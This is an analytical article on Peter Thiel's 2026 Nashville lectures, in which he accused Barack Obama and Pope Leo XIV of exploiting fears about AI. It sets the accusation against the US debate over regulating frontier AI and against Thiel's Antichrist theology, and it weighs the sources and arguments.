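# Peter Thiel's accusation that Pope Leo XIV and Barack Obama exploit fears about AI

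## Thiel, Obama, Pope Leo and the dispute over regulating AI

The American investor Peter Thiel gave two closed-door lectures in Nashville, on 28 September and 5 October 2026. In them he accused former president Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of criticising artificial intelligence (AI) because it is unpopular and attacking it would make them better liked. Politico obtained recordings and reported the remarks on 8 October. A week later, in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) described the remarks as an escalation of Thiel's campaign against AI regulation.

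Thiel's accusation, called the popularity charge here, concerns the two men's motives. The rules they ask for might be sensible even if the charge is correct, so an argument about how dangerous AI is cannot settle it. Thiel has also made a separate complaint, called the China charge here, about what such rules would do. According to Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, Thiel said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 that the pope was unintentionally serving Communist China by calling for AI regulation. This second charge does not depend on the pope's reasons for speaking.

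### The three men

Thiel made his fortune in technology. He co-founded the online payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and then Palantir, whose software lets government agencies combine and search large collections of data. Palantir's customers include the US Defense Department and the immigration enforcement agency. Thiel is also a longtime conservative donor. Smith recounts in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* that he supported Donald Trump early, went to the 2016 Republican convention as a delegate and helped JD Vance, now vice president, into politics.

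Obama, president from 2009 to 2017, holds no office and influences AI policy through the Democratic Party, whose leaders he still advises. At a fundraiser in September 2026, he urged Democrats to prepare a clear plan for AI. By Tuddenham's account, he did not press for any particular rule. Sargent (2026), in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving*, thought that most Democrats already held roughly the right position but were arguing for it too narrowly.

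Leo XIV, whom the cardinals elected in May 2025, is the first pope from the United States. He has no say over American law and works by teaching and persuasion. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of teaching and among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Leo's predecessor, Francis, also often spoke of the moral regulation of AI, as Fortune (2026) noted in an article on Thiel's talks in Rome. Some of what Leo asks for needs no legislation, such as his appeal to AI companies to build ethical guardrails into their models, but he has also called for stronger regulation. RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* presents him and Thiel as opposites on regulation. Thiel, who is a Christian but not a Catholic, had criticized Leo well before Nashville.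 The Advocate reported around the time of the Rome lectures that Thiel had called him "a woke American pope".

### The lecture tour

The Nashville lectures were nominally about the Antichrist, who in Christian teaching is a deceiver who appears before the end of the world. Thiel's definition, in transcripts of his San Francisco talks quoted by The Advocate, includes an "evil king or tyrant or anti-Messiah" who comes in the last days. In his theory, such a ruler would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe, whether from AI, nuclear war or climate change, and then offering safety in exchange for control. People who want to restrain AI therefore fit this theory before Thiel names any of them. The headline of *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the figure as "a tech and climate regulator", and critics have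 remarked that this also describes the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses.

In Nashville, Thiel also criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and Thiel holds that the movement has captured the minds of many people who build the technology.

He had been giving versions of these lectures for a year:

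- **San Francisco, September and October 2025.** Four sold-out sessions at the Commonwealth Club, under the auspices of the Acts 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit that tries to reach wealthy people in technology.
- **Paris, January 2026.** A closed-door appearance that became public through Le Monde and Politico. Lichtenberg (2026), writing about it in February, noted that Thiel had begun to use the climate activist Greta Thunberg as a central example.
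- **Rome, March 2026.** Four lectures by invitation only, a few blocks from the Vatican, in the week of 15 March. Hale (2026), in *JD Vance's Top Donor Brings His War on the Pope to Rome*, described Catholic institutions hurrying to distance themselves. Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, objected that Thiel's Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress".
- **Nashville, 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October 2026.** Four consecutive Monday evenings at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, about six hours of talk in all by the count of Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. The remarks that Politico reported come from the first two evenings. VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, covered the other two, in which Thiel turned to who or what the Antichrist might be.

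### What US law required in autumn 2026

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. In autumn 2026, no federal law required an American company to test such a model, show it to the government or get a licence before releasing it.

The nearest thing to a federal rule was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary procedure for developers. Agencies run classified tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and they jointly choose which partners get early access.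 Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The law firm King & Spalding summarises the window as 30 days before public release, but in the order itself the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which would normally come sooner. The order relies on compulsion only for crime, directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes.

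The order is mild, but it was a change in policy. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, and Lewis Brisbois, another law firm, calls the new one "a notable departure" for an administration that had consistently resisted anything it thought might slow the industry. The change came as officials were paying more attention to what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. The White House still denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding that this would be government overreach.

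In practice, the government may have gone much further than the order. CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told the network that the White House does not give approval for private companies' releases. But CNBC also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to a recent model, GPT-5.6, and it is hard for a company to treat such a government request as optional.

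The White House kept the details of the voluntary procedure secret, so outsiders had little means of checking it. Officials reviewed a draft with the companies on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported the same day that they did not plan to publish it. They finalised it that month, and it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, could not say which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it, but still called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the closest the United States came to government control of AI that autumn was the work of an administration with which Thiel has close ties, and neither Obama nor the pope was involved.

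New York and California have gone further and passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The federal government has been opposing state rules more generally. For example, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

### Who wanted which rules

People who called for "regulating AI" in autumn 2026 could mean safety tests before a model's release, outside evaluators, legal liability for harm, or agreements between countries. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in Congress, some to restrain the industry and some to help it grow.

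Testing before release is meant to catch a dangerous ability, such as skill at helping someone build a biological weapon, while the developer can still hold the model back. The most serious attempt to put some legal force behind such testing was a set of talks between three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text, and outsiders knew only what Reuters had learned from Senate aides, a lobbyist in the talks and one other person close to them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account that the bill would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were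 taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The senators disagreed mainly over who should run the tests, which are worth less if a company grades itself. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts on testing and verification. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan instead proposed outside audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, together with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates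 among the freeze's opponents and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan sponsored it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's separate complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Liability applies after a model causes damage, but a company that expects to pay for that damage has a reason to be careful beforehand, and no official has to approve anything. This appears to have been chiefly a Democratic cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own plan for catastrophic risks.

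None of this was close to becoming law when Thiel spoke. On 29 September, the morning after the first Nashville lecture, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the November elections. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive that change but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely.

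The Republicans Thune, Cruz, Obernolte and Hawley were all working on rules for AI in these negotiations, so the cause did not belong to the Democrats, let alone to Obama. This does not disprove the charge of seeking popularity, since Republicans can court voters too, but it makes Thiel's choice of two names look selective. He could also have named people in the industry. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models gain new capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly supported the idea.

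Agreements between countries were the least developed of the proposals in Washington. The argument for them is that a country that restrains only its own companies may fall behind, so each government wants assurance that others will restrain theirs too. Pope Francis had asked for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. American policy had not settled even preliminary questions. Conner leaves open, for example, whether a company that joins the White House procedure may still share its models with foreign governments. Thiel dislikes AI regulation in general, but his objection applies most strongly to international agreements, because a treaty with inspectors and penalties is the nearest real counterpart to the "one world government" he warns about in the lectures.

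## What Thiel said in Nashville, according to recordings and people who attended

Thiel spoke in private, and no complete transcript of the Nashville lectures appears to be public. The available sources are excerpts from secret recordings and accounts by people who attended. The accusation against Obama and the pope comes from the recordings. The attendees' accounts are more useful for the setting, the general argument, and the two October evenings after Politico's report.

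### The hall and its rules

The Pamphleteer, which calls itself Nashville's "alt-daily", and Meriwether Academy hosted the series. One $100 ticket covered all four evenings, according to The Pamphleteer's event page, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*. Each evening was to have an hour of lecture and then an hour of discussion and questions. Ticket holders would learn the address only shortly beforehand and would have to show photo ID at the door. The hosts described the series as a "closed-door, off-the-record event" and banned devices during the programme.

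Hundreds of people came to the first lecture, Motycka reported in the local weekly Nashville Scene, in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. A week later Motycka (2026), in *Thiel Becomes Nashville's Edgiest Pastor*, called the second "another widely attended lecture". Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, describes an audience of mostly white men, with front seats roped off for important guests. The audience faced a bare podium and a blood-red screen showing the series title and the hosts' logos.

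The first night had the strictest rules. Motycka reports that the venue barred journalists, pens and notebooks. Smiley, who attended, writes that the guards went further than the hosts' emailed instructions and made people hand over notebooks, pens, glasses cases, tins of nicotine pouches, make-up and Bibles. She never got her notebook back. The hosts later relaxed the rules for at least some attendees. A correspondent for the technology site Pirate Wires was allowed to bring a notebook from the second evening on and to write about what he heard, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*.

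Because of the confiscations, nobody could openly take notes on 28 September. Quotations from that evening almost certainly come from a hidden recording or from memory, which affects how far they can be trusted.

### Where the recordings came from

Despite the secrecy, the Scene had several full transcripts and recordings of the first lecture less than an hour after it ended, according to Motycka. Software probably produced the transcripts that quickly, and it gets names wrong and drops words, so the audio is better evidence. Politico's recordings cover the first two evenings. Tuddenham, whose Fortune article relays the remarks, does not say who made those recordings or whether they are the same ones the Scene received.

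Thiel's private talks had also leaked a year earlier. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) drew on recordings of the San Francisco series, and the press had also learned of his closed appearance in Paris. Thiel therefore had good reason to expect a leak in Nashville, and it would be a mistake to treat his remarks there as something he says only when he is sure no outsider is listening.

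The recordings seem unlikely to be fake, although convincing fake audio is now easy to make and a single anonymous recording would deserve some suspicion. Two newsrooms had recordings from the series, Thiel had already publicly attacked the pope's position on AI, and he does not appear to have disowned the quotations. His representatives did not respond to Politico's request for comment, so his side has neither confirmed nor disputed the quotations.

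### Obama, the pope and effective altruism

Thiel asked his audience why so many public figures were weighing in on AI. Tuddenham quotes him as answering that many people "know that AI is politically unpopular" and hope to use this "to boost their own popularity". He then said, "Both Obama and the pope fall into this category."

Thiel went on to say that Obama "knows the Democrats have no ideas" but that they "can at least oppose AI". The subject was topical because Obama had made his appeal for a Democratic AI plan in September. Thiel's remark does not quite match the general charge before it. Obama cannot run for president again, and Thiel describes him as looking for something that will help his party more than trying to be better liked himself.

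Thiel said Pope Leo "needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and "found it in AI". The quoted words do not mention *Magnifica Humanitas*, but Tuddenham places them in a passage aimed at the encyclical. If so, Thiel was accusing the pope of writing one of his weightiest teaching documents partly to distract from the abuse. That is a much more serious charge than seeking popularity, because it implies that the pope had something to hide.

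The Nashville accusation also differed from what Thiel had been saying about Leo. Walters and Hale (2026) reported in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* that at Aspen in June, and in Berlin four days before the first Nashville lecture, he had portrayed the pope as helping China without meaning to. In Nashville he portrayed Leo as knowing what he was doing. Both could be true, because a person can seek popularity deliberately and still overlook a side effect, but evidence that Leo is naive about China would not show that he is cynical about AI.

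Thiel's third target was effective altruism. He told the audience that its ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Brainwashed people believe what they say, so this complaint differs from the one against Obama and the pope, and makes that one harder to sustain. If a large share of the people who build AI sincerely fear it, for good reasons or bad, a politician or a pope who listens to them has a reason to worry that has nothing to do with popularity.

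Throughout the series, Thiel presents AI's opponents as obstacles to progress, but the closest thing to a direct statement of this view from Nashville is a paraphrase by a VisuNews reporter who signs as Jay PH and writes on the website Esoteric Media. By this account, Thiel said on 12 October that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky had crippled progress and held back both AI and exotic financial instruments, though the word "crippled" may be the reporter's own. Yudkowsky, a Californian writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, is one of the sincere opponents. In the same passage, Thiel also blames a fear of science that set in after the atomic bomb and the officials who manage that fear.

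Tuddenham's article directly quotes about 70 words from Thiel on Obama, the pope and effective altruism. Based on Motycka's figure of six hours for the whole series, the first two evenings lasted about three hours, or something like 25,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Tuddenham does not say on which evening Thiel made each remark, or whether he was lecturing or answering a question. The missing context could change how the quotes should be read, since Thiel may have gone on to give evidence about Leo's motives, or conceded that the pope was also sincerely worried, or been playing for a laugh. The sentences about AI's unpopularity, the two men and the Democrats appear to follow directly from one another, so missing context is fairly unlikely to change the core of the popularity charge. It could more easily change the meaning of the remarks about abuse and effective altruism, which are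 each quoted alone.

Tuddenham's article, published a week after Politico's, contains no reply from the Vatican or Obama's office. Even if neither replied, we could infer little from that, since a reply would have given the accusation more publicity.

### The two later evenings

The lecture on 12 October was called "Velocity of Antichrist". According to VisuNews, Thiel recapped the history he had already covered, then digressed on the writings of Pope Benedict XVI, religious art and Alexander the Great. Next he held out a fistful of cash and asked whether anyone knew what it was. He argued that money has only the value people see in it, asked who wanted some, and handed it over when someone said yes. VisuNews's reporter says Thiel has used this routine since PayPal's pitch meetings in 1999. A photograph published with Motycka's article on the final lecture shows him holding hundred-dollar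 bills on stage at a Bitcoin conference in 2022.

By financial freedom, Thiel meant being able to give cash to anyone, or take it from anyone, for any reason. He said the Antichrist would oppose this and impose strict controls on transactions throughout the world. This doesn't bear directly on Obama or the pope, but it suggests that Thiel's hostility to AI rules doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. He distrusts a whole class of controls, and an international system for tracking payments would worry him for much the same reasons as one for inspecting AI models.

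Two claims about the lectures spread online in early November, after the elections. The first, that Thiel had described Nashville as a capital of Protestantism, has a traceable source. Hale (2026), in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, quotes a tape of the closing minutes on 19 October, which someone in the hall made and a Nashville reporter obtained. On it Thiel calls the city "arguably the global capital of Protestantism". He tells his listeners not to leave finance, technology and politics to people in other cities, and to "get over your inferiority complex and fight". Hale has ties to both of the men Thiel accused. Lawfare introduced him on its podcast as the man who "ran Catholic outreach for President Obama", and his newsletter champions Leo. But he gives exact words from a recording, and they sound mostly like a speaker flattering his hosts. Hale also reports that Thiel called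 the Catholic Church a dubious ally, which is closer to an attack, but that remark is not among the words he quotes from the closing minutes.

The other claim was that Thiel had cast a future Democratic president who wants to regulate AI as a possible Antichrist. *PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* (Uniting Now, 2026) attributes this to leaked recordings but quotes none of Thiel's words on the point and names nobody who heard them. The post also paraphrases loosely elsewhere, saying that Thiel urged his audience to build Nashville into the capital of Protestantism, when on Hale's tape he says that it arguably is one already. People who followed the series to the end did not come away with a clear idea of who the Antichrist was. Motycka concluded that Thiel "never actually delivered his goods", and VisuNews's reporter complained that he was hedging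 about who or what the Antichrist might be. Thiel could still have mentioned a future president as one possibility among several, but until someone produces the passage, the claim should carry no weight in judging the accusation.

### How far the witnesses agree

Most of the detailed accounts come from people who dislike Thiel. The main exception is a roughly 10,000-word account in Pirate Wires.

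| Account | Outlet | Leaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motycka | Nashville Scene, a local weekly | Sceptical, often mocking | Recordings and transcripts, at least for the first evening |
| Smiley | Baptist News Global | Hostile; suggests that Thiel fits the description of the Antichrist himself | Attended, without her notebook on the first night |
| VisuNews | Esoteric Media | Hostile; calls Thiel a "self-aggrandizing crank" | Attended |
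| Pirate Wires correspondent, as described by Talking Points Memo | Pirate Wires, a right-wing technology site | Probably friendly; the site's founder works for Thiel's investment firm | Attended, with permission to write and with a notebook after the first day |

The Pirate Wires account calls for extra caution here because the summary of it comes from Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning site whose essayist calls Thiel's ideas "billionaire mumbo jumbo". Still, the summary's description of the lectures fits what the hostile witnesses say. The Pirate Wires correspondent was allowed to bring a notebook only after the first day, which is consistent with the confiscations that Motycka and Smiley describe.

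The accounts also match on the argument. In the Talking Points Memo summary, Thiel takes the phrase "peace and safety" from one of Paul's letters and applies it to global regulation, with the United Nations and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples. He argues that concern for safety has held back progress since some point between the atomic bomb and the moon landing. VisuNews's reporter, who thought the lectures were nonsense, describes the same argument about fear, managers and stagnation. Thiel very likely made this argument, since both a probable supporter and an open critic report it.

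They disagree about the argument's merits. VisuNews's reporter adds that Thiel's lectures repeatedly present his personal enemies, and social trends that threaten his investments, as forces of the Antichrist. This is the reporter's interpretation, and the reporter concedes that Thiel never says outright that people are on the Antichrist's side because they oppose him.

### Five claims to test

Thiel's remarks contain five separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

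1. **AI is politically unpopular.** Polls can show whether people dislike AI or fear it. But "politically" asks for more than dislike. Voters also have to care enough about AI for it to affect how they vote, or a politician has little to gain by attacking it.

2. **Obama and the pope took up AI to gain popularity.** This is a claim about motive and the hardest of the five to test. If AI really is unpopular, anyone who criticises it will please a lot of people, whatever his reasons, so the applause proves nothing. Dates are more useful. A man who raised the subject before the public had turned against AI, or who took positions on it that cost him support, probably had some other reason.

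3. **The Democrats have no other ideas.** Taken literally, a single serious Democratic proposal on any other subject would refute this. A fairer reading is that the party has no programme likely to win over voters and is using AI to fill the gap. Thiel also assumes that Obama wants Democrats to "oppose AI", which is different from asking them for a plan to regulate it.

4. **The pope needed a distraction from the abuse scandals.** For this to be plausible, the scandals should have been putting real pressure on Leo when he chose AI as a theme. It would help Thiel's case if Leo had said less about abuse as he said more about AI, and hurt it if the Church's interest in AI was older than his papacy.

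5. **Effective altruism has "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI.** Surveys can show how many of these people fear the technology. Whether they were talked into it is a separate matter. If the fear is just as common among researchers who have no connection with the movement, then brainwashing is a poor explanation for it.

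## The religious argument behind the accusation, in Thiel's lectures and essays

In Nashville, Thiel used Obama and the pope as examples in a larger argument about how a tyrant could take over the world by frightening people. He has published parts of that argument in two essays, written with Sam Wolfe, for the conservative religious magazine First Things: *Voyages to the End of the World* in November 2025 and *The Pope and the Antichrist* in July 2026. Both are mostly literary and theological interpretation, and they leave unclear what Thiel thinks of any actual AI law. He is more direct when speaking. His clearest account of how the tyrant would win is in an interview with Peter Robinson that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, and his bluntest remarks about living people are in the leaked San Francisco lectures of 2025.

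### From the atomic bomb to a world government

Thiel's account begins when people still trusted science. The 2025 essay opens with Francis Bacon, the English philosopher whose unfinished novella *New Atlantis* (1626) describes an island where a college of researchers has mastered nature. Thiel and Wolfe suspect that Bacon was a secret atheist and argue that the island's real ruler is the Antichrist. But they think later science fulfilled almost all of Bacon's hopes, with vaccines, telephones and steam locomotives. In their account, the machine guns of the First World War damaged people's optimism about science, and nuclear weapons ended it. They call Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, "the end of Baconian science".

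Fear then made world government respectable. The narrator of *One World or None*, a 1946 American propaganda film, told viewers that the United Nations must control atomic energy worldwide and that the choice was life or death. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, agreed that permanent peace required a world government. Thiel and Wolfe think that President Kennedy revived the idea in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They add that people have also come to fear AI, climate change and biological weapons since the Cold War.

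The next step in the argument is the claim that technological progress has slowed badly since sometime between the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Thiel did not need theology to reach it. Lichtenberg recalls that Thiel has argued for 30 years, on political and economic grounds, that regulation is the main obstacle to technology. The religious version explains why people put up with it. In this account, fear of catastrophe gives power to officials and experts who manage risk, and they hold research back. Michaelson reports in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* that Thiel, speaking in San Francisco, called stagnation and existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) "complementary, not contradictory". He meant that fear of disaster pushes a society into stagnation and also distracts people from noticing it.

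Thiel thinks stagnation is politically dangerous in itself. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that new technologies are dangerous but "it's even more dangerous not to do them". He argued that when an economy stops growing, one person can gain only if another loses, so people become nastier and the country drifts towards autocracy.

Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians warns of people who say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes, and Thiel treats the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. He concedes that there is nothing wrong with peace and safety, but argues that the slogan would have won a politician little support in 1750, when nobody expected a weapon that could kill everyone. When the alternative is extinction, he argues, people may accept almost anything. He therefore thinks the Antichrist would come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering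 to save people from it.

AI is one of Thiel's main examples. He told Robinson that if governments decide nobody anywhere may build a dangerous AI, they will have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that an authority able to do that could control the whole world. He compared it to an East Germany that nobody could escape, because there would be nowhere else to go, and guessed that taxes would be high.

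Thiel also names people he sees as serving the Antichrist. In a San Francisco lecture that Gizmodo dates to 15 September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been a mad scientist, but that today's is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Thiel once funded, according to Gizmodo's headline. Reason reports that in the second lecture he called these two and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist", or soldiers for a ruler who has yet to appear. According to The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025), Thiel believes more broadly that people who propose limits on technology threaten to bring about the destruction of the United States and worldwide totalitarian rule.

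If Obama and Leo have a place in this theory, it is as the Antichrist's helpers. Thiel expects the Antichrist to be young, because he has only one lifetime to conquer the world. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize'* quotes him at length on the number 33, the age at which Jesus and Alexander the Great are both supposed to have died. Obama was 65 and Leo 71 when Thiel spoke in Nashville, so both are too old to fit, though Thiel joked that 66 may be the new 33.

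Thiel doesn't deny that technology could destroy humanity. The 2025 essay restates the film's question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answers "Neither", saying that a Christian should pray for new miracles and new technologies. He told Robinson that people should worry about both dangers but "way more" about the Antichrist, because no one is worried about him. This is a weak reason, because a neglected danger may deserve more study than it gets, but that doesn't make it more likely than the danger people already fear.

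### Solovyov, Benedict XVI, Girard and Schmitt

Thiel bases his picture of the tyrant on a short tale of the Antichrist that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's villain is a charming humanitarian who writes a bestseller promising universal peace and prosperity. He says that Christ brought the sword, whereas he will bring peace. Thiel admires the story but thinks it has a "plot hole" because Solovyov never adequately explains why the world submits. Thiel's explanation is the fear of apocalyptic weapons, which nobody felt in 1900.

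The ending of the tale fits Thiel's argument less well. As Lichtenberg retells it, the Antichrist calls a church council and offers the Catholics, the Orthodox and the Protestants what each has always wanted. An old monk, Elder John, then asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His lack of faith exposes him as the Antichrist. Any ordinary pope would pass this test, which has nothing to do with world government or technology.

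Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, is the hero of the 2026 essay, which argues that he "believed he was living in the end times". Thiel and Wolfe have some good evidence. Benedict opened a lecture in New York in 1988 with Solovyov's Antichrist. In 2015 he wrote to a Slovak politician that the Antichrist's power was expanding, and in 2018 he told his biographer that it was natural to fear that power. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* says Thiel and Wolfe have proved their thesis, whereas Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says Thiel misunderstands him. The quotations show that Benedict took the Antichrist seriously. But in the 2018 interview he was complaining of an "anti-Christian creed" that society enforces by shunning people who oppose it, and someone can share that complaint and still want governments to inspect AI models.

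The essay connects Benedict with the politics of peace and safety through Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian and Benedict's former colleague at the University of Tübingen. Küng's "World Ethos" project sought peace among nations through dialogue among religions. Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Benedict saw Küng as a candidate for the Antichrist, though they admit that Benedict never named a suspect and left only "clues". The essay, published in First Things, does not discuss Leo, Obama or AI regulation. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people "understand and fear". The portrait of a technocrat who builds regulatory regimes, which Lichtenberg attributes to the essay, comes from Thiel's talks and interviews.

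René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford, argued that people learn what to want by copying one another, which makes them rivals for the same things. Communities have often restored peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Girard thought the Bible exposes scapegoating by taking the side of the innocent victim. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) notes that Thiel mainly uses the idea of copied desire. That idea probably explains his distrust of crowds, and he told Robinson that a world state would be "a global mob".

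Girard also wrote that the Antichrist boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised. When Robinson read this out, Thiel replied that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist". Thiel had thus linked effective altruism to the Antichrist at least two years before he attacked it in Nashville. Girard might not have approved, and Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* questions whether his thought explains Thiel's right-wing politics at all. Someone who accepts Girard's scapegoat theory should at least hesitate before telling a crowd that a young activist is a soldier of the Antichrist.

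Thiel takes the idea of the katechon from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933. The Greek word means "that which withholds" and comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, in which something unnamed holds back the "man of sin" until the end. Schmitt applied the idea to modern politics. He looked for a power that could stop the world from uniting under one government, and Michaelson writes that he found it in Hitler.

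Reason quotes Thiel calling the United States "the natural candidate for Katechon" and also for the Antichrist, since the strongest country is best placed both to resist a world state and to become one. According to Michaelson, Thiel hedged when someone asked whether Trump might be the katechon.

The katechon, which holds back the Antichrist, weakens Thiel's case against fear, because people can fear the Antichrist too. A leader who promises to stop him can ask for extraordinary powers, just as a leader who promises safety from AI can. Thiel seems willing to grant some such powers. In San Francisco, he spoke fondly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff", because the communists were so much worse, and praised the CIA of the 1960s, '70s and '80s for acting as a rogue agency.

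### Whether regulation leads where Thiel fears

The essays offer almost no evidence that regulation causes stagnation. They discuss Bacon, *Gulliver's Travels*, the superhero comic *Watchmen* and the pirate manga *One Piece*, but never compare a strictly regulated industry with a loosely regulated one. The dates also give the claim little support. Fear of the atomic bomb was intense by 1946, yet the next 25 years brought the transistor, the jet airliner and the moon landing. Thiel could answer that fear needed time to turn into institutions. But a slowdown that began around 1970 might have other causes, such as researchers having already made the easier discoveries.

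Some rules slow progress, and so do accidents. Requiring official approval for drugs delays them and keeps some useful ones from ever reaching patients. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned much of Europe against nuclear power, and stricter safety standards at that plant would have helped the industry. The effect of AI rules on progress therefore depends on the rules. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one the senators were discussing, would presumably slow progress far less than a ban.

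AI does not fit the stagnation thesis well, because it was advancing very fast in 2026, after 80 years in which fear had supposedly held science back. Thiel could reply that AI advanced quickly because American law had mostly left it alone, and that he wants to keep it that way. That is a reasonable defence of light regulation, but it is a much more modest claim than that the Antichrist's helpers have brought science to a halt. Michaelson adds that people who urge caution do not usually want to stop all science, and calls what they want prudence. Thiel's description has some basis in the case of Yudkowsky, who does want to halt the most advanced AI research, but little in the case of Obama, who asked his party for a plan.

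Thiel's argument about world government is stronger, at least for one kind of technology. If anyone with a laptop could build an AI capable of killing millions, a ban would work only if somebody enforced it everywhere, and the enforcers would need frightening powers. Bostrom has made essentially this argument in favour of global governance, and Robinson read some of it aloud in the interview. Thiel accepts the reasoning but still rejects global governance.

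But training a frontier model in 2026 took enormous data centres that only a few companies could afford. Inspectors could watch those buildings without reading anyone's keystrokes. If the cost fell far enough, Thiel's worry would become much more serious.

National rules are different. The Senate bill would have strengthened a nation state by giving the US commerce secretary new powers, and Thiel wants to preserve independent nation states. National rules could lead to world government only if countries that restrain their own companies press others to do the same. That pressure is real, but it usually produces treaties, and treaties have not so far created a world state. Nuclear weapons are the best test, because Thiel's own story starts with them. In 1946 the choice was supposed to be one world or none. Governments instead negotiated a set of limited agreements, including the Non-Proliferation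 Treaty of 1968, which relies on international inspectors, and 80 years later there is neither a world government nor a nuclear wasteland. The agreements have gaps, and the world may have been lucky, but they are a third way of the kind Thiel says he is looking for.

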